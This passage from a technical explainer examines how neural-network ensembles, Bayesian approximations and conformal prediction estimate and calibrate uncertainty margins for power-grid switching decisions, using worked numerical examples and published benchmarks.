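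They suspect the main cause is regularisation, which covers techniques such as stopping training early and keeping weights small to prevent a network from memorising noise. These techniques also smooth out real features of the data, such as a sudden rise. Every member is trained with the same techniques on the same records, so every member smooths away the same rise. The members then give similar wrong predictions, so the spread between them stays small.

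The error does not vanish from the calculation. It turns up in the noise estimate. A network trained with the loss given earlier learns its average squared miss, and that miss has two sources. If *f*(*x*) is the true average outcome for an input, *f̂*(*x*) the network's prediction and σ²(*x*) the true noise variance, the network's noise estimate tends towards

(*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*))² + σ²(*x*).

Suppose that on hot, still afternoons the loading after this switch averages 94%, with a noise variance of 4, but all five networks have smoothed over this pattern and predict about 88%. Their squared errors on such afternoons averaged 6² + 4 = 40 in training, so each network's estimated noise variance is about 40. Their predictions nearly agree, so the spread is close to zero. The display shows 88%, with a 95% range from about 76% to 100%, and labels all of the uncertainty as noise.

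That range would contain nearly every outcome, so a coverage test would not reveal the problem. But the uncertainty is mislabeled as noise, and an operator who believes the label will see no point in running a simulator, although a good one would have shown 94% straight away. The error is worse if the training data contained no such afternoons, because the networks then had no misses to learn from. The noise estimate stays near 4, and the range is 84% to 92%, which leaves out the average outcome. Google's cooling predictors, which had learned to ignore the action, had this kind of shared fault.

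Jiménez and colleagues tested the argument on an invented function, so they knew the truth. The function oscillates rapidly with almost no noise at the left end of its range, then becomes simple and noisy towards the right. They trained an ensemble of ten networks. They also generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, to measure the full variation due to the choice of dataset and the randomness in training. At the left end, the ensemble failed to follow the oscillations and estimated substantial noise where there was almost none, and its networks' predictions showed little spread. The table gives averages over the whole range.

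| Average over test points | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread (variance) | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Full variation over datasets and random starts (variance) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Distance of the prediction from the truth | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Gap between estimated and true noise | 0.235 | 0.122 |

A variance of 0.007 is a standard deviation of about 0.08, roughly half the actual error. With five times the data, both the standard deviation and the error shrank, but the standard deviation was still too small by a similar proportion.

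The invented function has a region designed to be hard, so it shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. The failure was milder on the taxi data. The ensemble's average noise estimate was 0.1222, only 0.0004 away from the reference value, though the gap was larger on the trips that the networks predicted worst. The reference value is itself an estimate from five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips, so any error those networks shared would be hidden in it.

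Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the ensemble's spread as a lower bound on model uncertainty and checking separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, for errors the models share. The test of Google's cooling predictors that varied one setting at a time used expert knowledge for this check.

### Ensembles against other methods

In recent comparisons, ensembles rank near the top on some measures and well down on others. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library with its own benchmarks, tested several kinds of five-member ensemble on predicting house prices and concrete strength. Full ensembles did best, and versions built from smaller networks, which need less compute, did less well.

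Wizgall and colleagues ran a harder test on 13 real datasets. They replaced the outcomes with ones generated from known functions and known noise, so they could calculate the correct uncertainty at every point, then scored 17 methods against it. They define correct model uncertainty as the sum of two parts: the variance of the functions that remain plausible given the data, and the squared distance between the method's prediction and the average of those functions. The second part includes shared error. Every method's estimates tracked the variance alone better than the sum, which supports the shared-error argument well beyond one invented function. The two methods that came closest overall use Gaussian processes rather than ensembles. Gaussian processes are models whose uncertainty depends on how far an input lies from the training data.

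Ensembles did better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Those trained on white wines and tested on red ones ranked sixth of 17 when the red wines were easy to identify by their distance from the training data, and first when the test removed that clue. Their first-place score was only 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, so an operator could not rely on it.

The closest match to a physical control problem is the car study by Tangsali and colleagues at Nvidia. They replaced a slow airflow simulator with an ensemble of five networks, none of which estimated noise. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time on the kind of car it had trained on, and its typical errors were three times the stated standard deviation. Rescaling the ranges on held-out data brought coverage to 95%. The simulator gives the same output for the same input, so noise caused none of the shortfall. Mistakes shared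 by the networks would make the spread small relative to the error, and estimating the spread from only five members probably added to the shortfall.

A Gaussian-process method reached 90% on the same cars without rescaling. Its estimate of model uncertainty made up only about a tenth of the total standard deviation. Nearly all the width came from a second output that had learned the typical size of the network's errors. The ensemble lacked such an output, although Lakshminarayanan and colleagues included one in their original method. Anyone building a margin for the switching proposal should keep this noise output even if the training data come from a noise-free simulator, but should not call the result noise.

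## Estimating model uncertainty with Bayesian approximations

Bayesian methods assign a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights, based on how plausible the setting seemed beforehand and how well it fits the recorded switches. An ensemble roughly approximates this with the handful of networks that training happened to produce, each counted equally. The full distribution has a precise meaning when the method's assumptions hold, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so engineers have to choose among approximations that fail in different ways.

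### Prior, posterior and average

The recipe has three steps.

1. Choose a prior *p*(*w*) over the weights *w*. The usual choice is a separate bell curve for each weight.
2. Update the prior with the data *D* by Bayes' rule, *p*(*w*|*D*) = *p*(*D*|*w*) *p*(*w*) / *p*(*D*). The term *p*(*D*|*w*) is the probability of the recorded outcomes if *w* were the right weights. The result, *p*(*w*|*D*), is the posterior.
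3. For a new case *x*, average the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability: *p*(*y*|*x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y*|*x*, *w*) *p*(*w*|*D*) d*w*.

All the weight settings that fit the three recorded outage afternoons well remain fairly probable, and the model uncertainty is the spread of their predictions for today.

The integral is hard to compute, and so is *p*(*D*), which is another integral over all the weights. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, attribute the difficulty to the number of weights and the nonlinear way a network combines them. One of their networks had 2,642 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Trying just ten values for each weight would mean evaluating 10²⁶⁴² combinations.

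### One weight, worked exactly

With a single weight and no nonlinearity, the calculation takes one line. Suppose the change in a line's loading, in percentage points, is *y* = *wx* + noise, where *x* is the output of a nearby wind farm in tens of megawatts. The prior for *w* is a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. Past cases have a sum of squared inputs, Σ*x*², of 99, as 99 afternoons at *x* = 1 would give. The standard formula for linear models is

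posterior variance = 1 / (Σ*x*²/noise variance + 1/prior variance) = 1 / (99 + 1) = 0.01.

The prior has the same effect as one extra afternoon of data at *x* = 1. Since the prediction multiplies the weight by *x*, its model variance is 0.01*x*², which is 0.01 at *x* = 1 and 1.0 at *x* = 10. With noise added, the 95% range is the prediction ± 1.97 points at 10 megawatts and ± 2.77 points at 100 megawatts. The calculation widens the range away from the data without a separate rule.

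A neural network does not reliably behave this way. Its last layer multiplies weights by features that earlier layers compute from the inputs. The model variance grows only as long as these features do. Suppose the feature is tanh(*x*), a common choice that levels off at 1, and the weight again has variance 0.01. The model variance is 0.0058 at an input of 1, 0.0100 at an input of 10 and still 0.0100 at an input of 1,000. An extreme input therefore gets no wider a margin than a moderately unusual one. The rectified linear unit, also common, keeps growing in one direction but outputs zero in the other, where it contributes no variance.

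### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, the software switches off a random share of the network's units. Engineers normally turn dropout off before they use the network, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on:

1. Train one network with dropout before every layer of weights.
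2. For a new case, run the network *T* times, switching off a new random set of units each time.
3. Take the average of the *T* outputs as the prediction. Their variance estimates model uncertainty, and adding a constant for noise gives the total variance.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" proves that Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions with units randomly switched off, approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. The method's noise constant depends on the dropout rate, the amount of data, the penalty on large weights and a chosen length-scale. It is the same for every input, so it does not increase in noisier conditions such as storms.

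Monte Carlo dropout is appealing because a network that already uses dropout needs no retraining, and the runs can be done in parallel. If they are done one after another at 20 milliseconds each, 100 runs for each of the 405 single actions on the 14-substation test grid would take 13.5 minutes.

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method by training networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolating from them. Far from the data, the networks predicted implausible values with or without dropout, but leaving dropout on gave those predictions a wide uncertainty band. The band's width depended on the type of unit, as the tanh calculation suggests. For a network of tanh units, they drew the band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

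Osband objected in 2016 that the spread from dropout need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restate the objection with a corrected derivation. They prove that copying every case in the dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Their simplest example is a linear network of *d* units that estimates an average. If each unit stays on with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the output is

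σ = μ √((1 − *p*) / (*dp*)),

where μ is the mean output. With 100 units and *p* = 0.9, σ is always 3.3% of μ. For a predicted loading of 88%, that is 2.9 points, whether the network has learned from sixteen switches or 16,000. For a predicted loading of 44% it is 1.5 points, although nothing about the evidence has improved. Changing the penalty on large weights does not alter the ratio.

Osband and colleagues call their proof somewhat contrived, since nobody trains on copied data, but it is directly relevant to control. They prove that an agent choosing between two actions by sampling from the dropout distribution would keep picking the worse one at some minimum rate forever.

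*Concrete Dropout* partly addresses this by learning the dropout rate during training, so the spread can adapt as data arrive. Osband and colleagues accept that this helps but point out that it guarantees nothing about the remaining error. Others have changed what dropout switches off. In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, Amini and Soleimany (2018) exploited the correlation between neighbouring features in a driving network. They report a better fit and tighter uncertainty estimates, though tighter estimates are better only if they are still wide enough to cover the actual error.

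### Variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution *q*(*w*), adjusting *q* to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. This divergence cannot be computed directly because it depends on the unknown posterior. Engineers instead maximise the evidence lower bound, which they can estimate from samples of the weights. The bound and the divergence sum to a constant, so raising the bound lowers the divergence.

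The most common *q* is the mean-field approximation, in which every weight has its own independent bell curve. Each training step draws a weight as *w* = μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and adjusts μ and σ. The network stores two numbers for every weight, and training is noisier and often slower. Each prediction also needs many draws. Farris and colleagues used 20.

Independence is a costly assumption when inputs move together. Suppose two wind farms affect the line, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and on nine past afternoons both ran at an input of 1. The data pin down the sum of the weights but say little about how to divide it. With the same prior and noise as before, the exact and mean-field model variances are:

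| Today's situation | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Both farms running, as on all past afternoons | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| One farm shut down | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The mean-field margin is too wide on the familiar afternoon and less than half the correct width on the unfamiliar one. It even narrows when a farm shuts down. These errors occur because the best independent bell curve for *w*₁ has the variance that *w*₁ would have if *w*₂ were known, here 1/(9 + 1). *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* quotes MacKay's 1992 verdict that ignoring such correlations is "no good", and Hinton and van Camp's reply that it was unclear how much was lost in variational learning.

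Many reinforcement learning controllers learn the value of a state by matching it to the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the next grid configuration is worth 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and there is no reward in between. The present configuration should then also be worth 50 ± 10. Osband and colleagues prove that fitting a variational estimate by squared error gives 50 ± 0, even if the variational family could represent the right answer, because any spread in the estimate adds to the expected squared error. A loss that compares whole distributions might avoid this, but most such controllers used squared error at the time.

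### Laplace and last-layer methods

The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the usual way and measures how steeply the training loss rises around the final weights. The steeper the rise, the more tightly the data constrain the weights. Engineers then fit a bell curve whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In the one-weight example, the loss is ½Σ(*y* − *wx*)² + ½*w*², its second derivative is 99 + 1 = 100, and the variance is 0.01. The approximation is exact in this case because the loss is a parabola.

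For a network with a million weights, the matrix of second derivatives has a trillion entries. Keeping only its diagonal reintroduces the wind-farm error. A common compromise is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. With 100 features and one output, the matrix then has 10,000 entries, and the model variance can be computed from a single run of the network. Variational methods can be restricted to the last layer in the same way.

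A bell curve around one solution leaves out quite different weights that fit the data equally well, some of which an ensemble would find by training from other random starts. Last-layer methods also treat the features as certain, so feature collapse affects them as it does sub-ensembles.

### Long sampling runs

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the true posterior. It treats a setting of the network's weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the training loss. The software gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for a few steps, then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the frequency of visits match the posterior in the long run. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, note that the method assumes nothing about the posterior's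 shape.

With ten steps of motion per sample, a thousand samples take about 10,000 passes through the full training data in the method's standard form, where ordinary training might take a few hundred. Researchers therefore run it mainly on small networks, as a reference for judging methods that need less computation. It is a good reference only if the run is long enough, because a chain that never reaches a separate region of good weights gives a margin that is too narrow, with no sign of the problem in the samples.

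### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts the prior on the predicted function instead of on weights. A formula called the kernel sets how similar the outcomes at two inputs are expected to be, usually less similar the farther apart the inputs are. The posterior can then be computed exactly.

Suppose the prior standard deviation for the loading is 10 points, the noise is 4 points, and the model has data from one past afternoon. With a standard bell-shaped kernel, the model uncertainty is 3.7 points for an identical afternoon. It rises to 8.3 points for an afternoon one length-scale away (the kernel's unit of distance), and to 10 at three length-scales. The uncertainty stops growing here too, but at the prior standard deviation, which someone chose to represent having no relevant data.

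The exact solution requires inverting a matrix with a row for each training case, so doubling the data multiplies the computation by about eight. The kernel also has to measure similarity sensibly, which is difficult with hundreds of grid measurements because two afternoons can be close on nearly all of them and still differ in the one breaker that matters.

Hybrid designs put a Gaussian process on top of features computed by a neural network. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software library with its own benchmark, includes a version called SNGP. SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch distances, so that inputs far apart should stay far apart in the features. It then approximates the Gaussian process with 1,024 fixed random features, which keeps the computation close to that of a single network.

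### Evidential networks

Evidential networks output their uncertainty directly, without sampling. To classify an outcome into *K* categories, the network outputs an amount of "evidence" for each category and adds 1 to each amount. Dividing each of these sums by their total gives the category probabilities. The model uncertainty, called the vacuity, is *K* divided by the same total.

For example, the loading after the switch could be divided into three categories: below 90%, from 90% to 100%, and above 100%. If the evidence for them is 27, 0 and 0, adding 1 to each gives 28, 1 and 1. The probability of staying below 90% is then 28/30, or 93%, and the vacuity is 3/30, or 0.1. With no evidence, each category has a probability of one third and the vacuity is 1. A related design for numerical predictions outputs the parameters of a distribution over means and variances.

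This method needs the least compute of those covered here, with one training run and one pass per prediction, but it has the weakest justification. The training data record the loading on each afternoon but not how sure the network should have been, so the amount of evidence depends heavily on the training loss, which includes a penalty that pushes unsupported evidence towards zero. Hofman and colleagues set the final strength of that penalty to 1.0 on one image collection and 0.01 on another. An evidence value of 27 therefore does not mean that the training data contained 27 similar afternoons.

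### Bayesian networks against ensembles

Farris and colleagues tested variational networks on predicting the energy of titanium dioxide structures and the forces on their atoms, using quantum-mechanical calculations for 7,815 structures as reference values. They compared an ensemble of five ordinary networks with a mean-field network and a "radial" one, whose design ties the weights together. They trained every model five times, on all the training data and on a fifth of it, and used the same test set throughout. The table gives the results for energy.

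| | Ensemble of five | Mean-field | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all data (meV per atom) | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| Average error, one fifth of data (meV per atom) | 35 | 54 | 77 |
| Calibration error, all data | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Calibration error, one fifth of data | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with actual error, all data | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with actual error, one fifth of data | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
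| Time to predict the test set (seconds) | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The radial network had the lowest calibration error, which is the typical gap between stated and actual coverage. But it was the worst at assigning its widest ranges to its worst predictions, and with a fifth of the data it made some very large errors with very narrow ranges. Coverage measures only how often the true value falls within the range, regardless of how far off the misses are. An operator relying on the radial network would have had ranges that were right about as often as stated, but little warning of the worst errors.

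The Bayesian networks saved little training time. On all the data, the ensemble took 1.3 hours to train, the mean-field network 1.2 and the radial network 0.9. The ensemble's accuracy advantage did not carry over to a second dataset of 7,165 small organic molecules, where the Bayesian networks had slightly smaller errors, about 13 against 15 meV per atom on a measure that gives large errors more weight. The ensemble's uncertainty still correlated better with its error, at 0.44 against 0.15 and 0.11 for the Bayesian networks. These networks were very small, and larger ones might behave differently.

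The probly benchmark, from November 2026, covers more methods but uses photographs. Hofman and colleagues ran each method three times and scored it on two tasks. In the rejection task, the software discards the test photographs with the highest uncertainty first, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. In the second task, the score is the chance that an unfamiliar kind of photograph gets a higher model uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

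| Method | Rejection, ImageNet | Unfamiliar images, ImageNet | Rejection, CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.894 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.930 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.835 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.901 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.708 | 0.994 | 0.861 |
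| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Evidential | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.890 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |

Most of the Bayesian approximations did no better than the class probabilities of one ordinary network, shown in the first row, and several did worse. Laplace was the exception on unfamiliar ImageNet photographs, where it matched the ensemble, but it lost its advantage on CIFAR-10. The ensemble was best or nearly best everywhere, but it took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, against 3 for a single model. Dropout and the mean-field network needed 100 runs per prediction and gained little from them. The choice of settings may explain some of these results. Hofman and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5, while Gal and Ghahramani had used 0.1 or 0.2 in their carbon dioxide test.

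A third task was to choose which unlabelled cases to label next, the task for which model uncertainty should be most useful. On two datasets of tabular records, which resemble grid data more than photographs do, most methods did worse than a plain network trained on randomly chosen cases. Choosing cases by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by model uncertainty. A grid company should be wary of using these estimates to decide which conditions to simulate next.

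All three scores measure how well a method ranks cases, not whether its 95% ranges contain the loading 95% of the time. The benchmark can therefore help an engineer choose a method for flagging proposals but not one for setting the width of a margin.

### A driving controller with guarantees

In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues applied these approximations to a neural network controller that chose a steering angle from a simulated car's camera image. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, mean-field variational inference and dropout on its final layers, and gave a statistical guarantee for two quantities.

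One is the controller's confidence in a decision, defined as the share of posterior samples whose steering angle falls within a set distance of the chosen one. The other is the probability that the car stays within safe limits for a whole run. Either can be estimated to within θ, with probability at least 1 − γ, from

*n* > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

independent samples. For θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, that means 738 samples of the network's weights, or 738 simulated runs.

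The guarantee for whole runs is much more valuable than the one for a single decision, because its samples come from the simulator, so the bound concerns what the car does. The samples for a single decision come from the network's approximate posterior, and the bound ensures only that 738 samples describe that posterior well. If all 738 steer the car into a wall, the confidence is still close to 100%.

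The confidence signal was still useful. The car slowed down and alerted the driver when confidence fell below 0.7, and braked and handed over control below 0.6. On a road with an obstacle, these responses raised the variational controller's probability of a safe run from 0.00 to 0.90. In the conditions the controller had trained on, the car stayed safe without stopping to hand over. The team had chosen the thresholds after seeing how uncertainty rose on earlier runs towards an obstacle, so the result does not show that the same thresholds would work for a different hazard.

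Controllers trained only in clear weather were tested on a roundabout in several weather conditions, without the warning system. The variational controller stayed safe on 91% of runs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the closest approximation to the posterior but stayed safe on 77%, because its decisions varied more and took the car outside the limits more often. Dropout was safe on every run in clear weather but failed badly in rain, which lowered its overall rate to 58%.

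### When a 95% credible interval is right 95% of the time

If the true weight were drawn from the prior and the data were generated exactly as the model describes, 95% credible intervals would contain the true weight 95% of the time over many repetitions of this process. With an approximation, the computed posterior must also be close to the exact one.

A network's prior rarely deserves that much trust. The engineer in the earlier example based a prior on a design study of the line, but no such study exists for a network's individual weights. Farris and colleagues use an automated search to choose the prior's width. Osband and colleagues prefer to express prior beliefs about the network's output, which involves far fewer quantities than the weights.

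In the one-weight model, a poor prior does the most harm where data are scarce. The prior for *w* is centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true value is 4. After three past afternoons at an input of 1, the 95% credible interval for *w* would contain the true value in only about 48% of repetitions, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. After 99 afternoons, the figure would be about 93%. If the true value were 0, the interval would contain it in about 98% of repetitions after three afternoons.

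More data of the same kind cannot correct a model that has the wrong form. Suppose the loading really rises with the square of the wind farm's output, and all 99 past afternoons were at an input of 1. A straight line fits them well, with a weight close to 1. At an input of 3, the model predicts a rise of about 3 points, with a 95% range from 1 to 5, but the true average rise is 9. Another thousand afternoons at an input of 1 would narrow the range slightly but leave it centered near 3. Only loadings measured at higher inputs would reveal the error.

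## Calibrating the margin on held-out data

Ensembles and Bayesian approximations can both produce a margin that is too narrow, and engineers can't detect this from the calculation alone. To check, they hold out past cases from training, compute a range for each one, and count how many ranges contain the measured loading.

### Stated and actual coverage

Suppose a grid company has held out 99 past switching actions and the loadings that followed them. The ensemble of five gives a prediction and a total standard deviation for each one, as it does for today's proposal (88%, with a standard deviation of 3.95 points). The engineers count at several stated levels and get these invented results:

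| Stated coverage | Half-width, in standard deviations | Cases inside the range, of 99 | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 39 | 39.4% |
| 80% | 1.28 | 67 | 67.7% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 79 | 79.8% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 86 | 86.9% |

Coverage falls short at all four levels, and chance is an unlikely explanation. A margin with a true coverage of 95% would miss 13 or more of 99 cases in only about one test in 750. Checking several levels is useful because real errors often do not follow a bell curve. With many small errors and a few huge ones, the ranges can be too wide at the 50% level and too narrow at the 95% level.

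*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) averages the gaps in such a table into one number, the regression calibration error. Here it is (10.6 + 12.3 + 10.2 + 8.1)/4 = 10.3 points. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) instead compares the shares of cases within one, two and three standard deviations with the 68%, 95% and 99.7% expected from a bell curve.

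These counts don't distinguish loadings above the range from those below it, although only high loadings can overload the line. If 12 of the 13 misses at the 95% level were high, the operator's risk would be nearly double that of an even split. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) defines a forecast as calibrated if, for every probability *p*, the outcome falls below the forecast's *p*-quantile in a fraction *p* of cases. Each end of the range is therefore checked separately.

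Several measures combine coverage with the average width. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 measures on 26 datasets and found that they often ranked the same predictions differently. A developer could therefore pick whichever measure makes a repair look successful.

Wibbeke and colleagues found two measures the most dependable. The coverage width-based criterion multiplies the average width by a penalty if coverage falls short of the target. The penalty depends on a constant that the engineer chooses. With 86.9% coverage and a 95% target, a constant of 10 multiplies the width by 3.3, and a constant of 50 multiplies it by 59. The expected normalised calibration error groups cases by their stated standard deviation and compares that standard deviation with each group's typical error. If cases with a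 stated standard deviation of 4 points have a typical error of 5.2 points, that group is off by 30%. This measure is more useful for a control room because it tests whether wide margins go with large errors.

### Rescaling a margin that fails

The simplest repair multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor. The invented errors are about 1.3 times as large as stated, so a factor of 1.3 brings all four levels close to their targets. If the errors do not follow a bell curve, no single factor will fix every level. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* instead learns a curve that links stated to observed frequencies, then uses it to find the stated level that gives the desired observed frequency. In the example, the range that the ensemble labels 99% contains about 95% of outcomes, so the display would show that range when the operator asks for 95%.

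Neither repair adds information about which cases are difficult. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) tested the curve method on standard benchmark datasets. Average calibration improved and the ranges became wider, but calibration barely improved within the worst-calibrated groups.

A margin scaled to just reach the target coverage on held-out cases will have slightly lower coverage on new ones. With 20 held-out cases, the narrowest scaling that contains 19 of them appears to give 95% coverage, but the chance that it contains a new case is 19/21, or 90.5%. Conformal prediction corrects for this difference exactly.

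### Split conformal prediction

The version that engineers use most is split conformal prediction, which takes five steps:

1. Train the networks on one part of the data and hold out the other *n* cases.
2. Give each held-out case a score, *s* = |*y* − μ| / σ, where *y* is the measured loading, μ the prediction and σ the stated standard deviation.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the miss rate α that is acceptable, and take the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
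5. For a new case, display the range μ ± *q*σ.

With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th score is 2.6. The range for today's proposal becomes 88 ± 2.6 × 3.95, or 77.7% to 98.3%. The uncorrected range was 80.3% to 95.7%, so the headroom at the upper end shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.7.

An operator who cares only about overloads can have the engineers score each error with its sign, as (*y* − μ)/σ. If the 95th signed score is 2.1, the upper bound on the loading is 88 + 2.1 × 3.95 = 96.3%, again with 95% coverage.

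The proof is a counting argument. If today's switch arises in the same way as the 99 held-out cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. The true loading falls outside the range only if today's score exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 held-out scores. Its rank is then between 96 and 100, which has a probability of 5%.

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the hundred cases is equally probable. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy it. The argument does not assume a bell curve, an accurate network or a correct σ. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the coverage holds even if the model fits very badly, though the ranges are then wide.

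The scores have to come from held-out cases because networks fit their training data too closely, so their errors there are smaller than on new cases. Holding cases out leaves fewer for training. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by adding today's case to the training data with a guessed loading and retraining, once for each candidate loading. With 100 candidates and an ensemble of five networks, that would take 500 training runs for each proposal.

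Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in the method. Scoring by plain error, without dividing by σ, gives every case a range of the same width. Conformalized quantile regression trains networks to predict the ends of the range, then scores each held-out case by how far the loading lies outside it. Loadings inside the range get a negative score. If the networks predict 81% to 96% and the 95th score is 1.5 points, the corrected range is 79.5% to 97.5%. This range need not be symmetric around 88%, which suits a line whose loading can jump up further than it can drop.

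### What the 95% promises

The method guarantees that the range contains the true loading with probability at least 1 − α, taken over the draw of both the held-out cases and the new case. If many companies each collected 99 cases, computed their own *q* and then met one new case from the same conditions, at least 95% of them would find the loading inside their range. But a single company has one calibration set and may use its *q* for months.

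For that company, the true coverage over all future cases depends on which 99 cases it collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the cases are independent and no scores tie, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(95, 5). The mean is 0.95 and the variance is α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.022. About 44% of companies that calibrate this way on 99 cases would have a true coverage below 95%, and about 2.5% would have one below 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a company draws a calibration set that gives low coverage.

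| Held-out cases | Rank of the score used for 95% | Standard deviation of true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 (no such score, so the range is infinite) | – | – |
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 99 | 95 | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950 | 0.7 points | practically zero |

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows how to use this to choose the size of the calibration set. Keeping the true coverage within one percentage point of 95% for 95% of calibration sets takes about 1,800 cases. The same mathematics shows that with 99 held-out cases, the coverage a company observes over the next 100 switches has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so 90 hits out of 100 would not prove that anything had gone wrong.

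A company can also guard against held-out data that happens, by chance, to give too narrow a margin. Using the 98th of the 99 scores instead of the 95th gives at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If that score is 3.0, today's range runs from about 76% to 99.9%, leaving almost no headroom.

The margin's guarantee depends on new cases arising in the same way as the held-out ones. This assumption fails if conditions have shifted, or if the controller's own actions change the situations it meets. It can also fail because the records contain only switches that operators decided to carry out, while a learned controller may propose switches that no operator would have tried.

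### Where the misses fall

As with the stormy hours described earlier, full coverage on 90% of cases and 50% coverage on the other 10% still averages 95%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% ranges are wrong for every patient under 25. The ranges can still have 95% coverage overall if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

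Conformal prediction can easily produce results like these because it applies one threshold to every case. Suppose the ensemble does not widen its margins in storms, so the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in calm hours and 3 in stormy ones. If nine-tenths of the held-out hours are calm, the threshold is about 2.5. The ranges then contain the true loading in 99% of calm hours and 60% of stormy hours.

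Engineers can look for weak spots by measuring coverage separately in each group of cases, but the results are unreliable when groups are small. Even if the true coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, the coverage measured in groups of 20 held-out cases would differ from 95% by about 3.6 points on average. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, suggest training a classifier to predict, from the inputs, whether the range will contain the outcome. If the classifier predicts better than a constant answer of 95% on cases it did not train on, coverage must be uneven.

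If coverage is 100% in 90% of cases and 50% in the other 10%, overall coverage is exactly on the 95% target, but a perfect classifier would find an average gap of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9 points. A weaker classifier would find a smaller gap, so the measured gap is a lower bound, and a small one does not prove that coverage is even.

### Why no method can promise 95% in every situation

Operators would like 95% coverage in the exact situation they face. Theorists proved that no method can provide this in a useful form without assumptions about the data, and Barber and colleagues later extended the result to a weaker requirement.

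This example adapts a proof from the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues to a power grid. Take a situation described by continuous measurements, such as exact temperatures and power flows. Imagine a second grid that is identical to the first, except that one time in a million it is in exactly this situation and the loading is then 300%. If a method guarantees 95% coverage in every situation on every grid, its range for this situation on the second grid must include 300% at least 95% of the time.

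But 99 held-out cases from the second grid would differ from those of the first only about one time in 10,000. The method almost always receives the same data from both grids, so it must include 300% on the first grid almost as often as on the second. The same argument works for any other loading, so the average width of the range is infinite. This applies to every grid with continuous inputs, including well-behaved ones. A method can keep the promise only by doing something useless, such as displaying an infinite range 95% of the time and an empty one otherwise.

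Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to get it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can give ranges that are substantially narrower on average. With 99 held-out cases, the rank for 99.5% coverage is 100, so the range is infinite. A finite range requires at least 199 cases.

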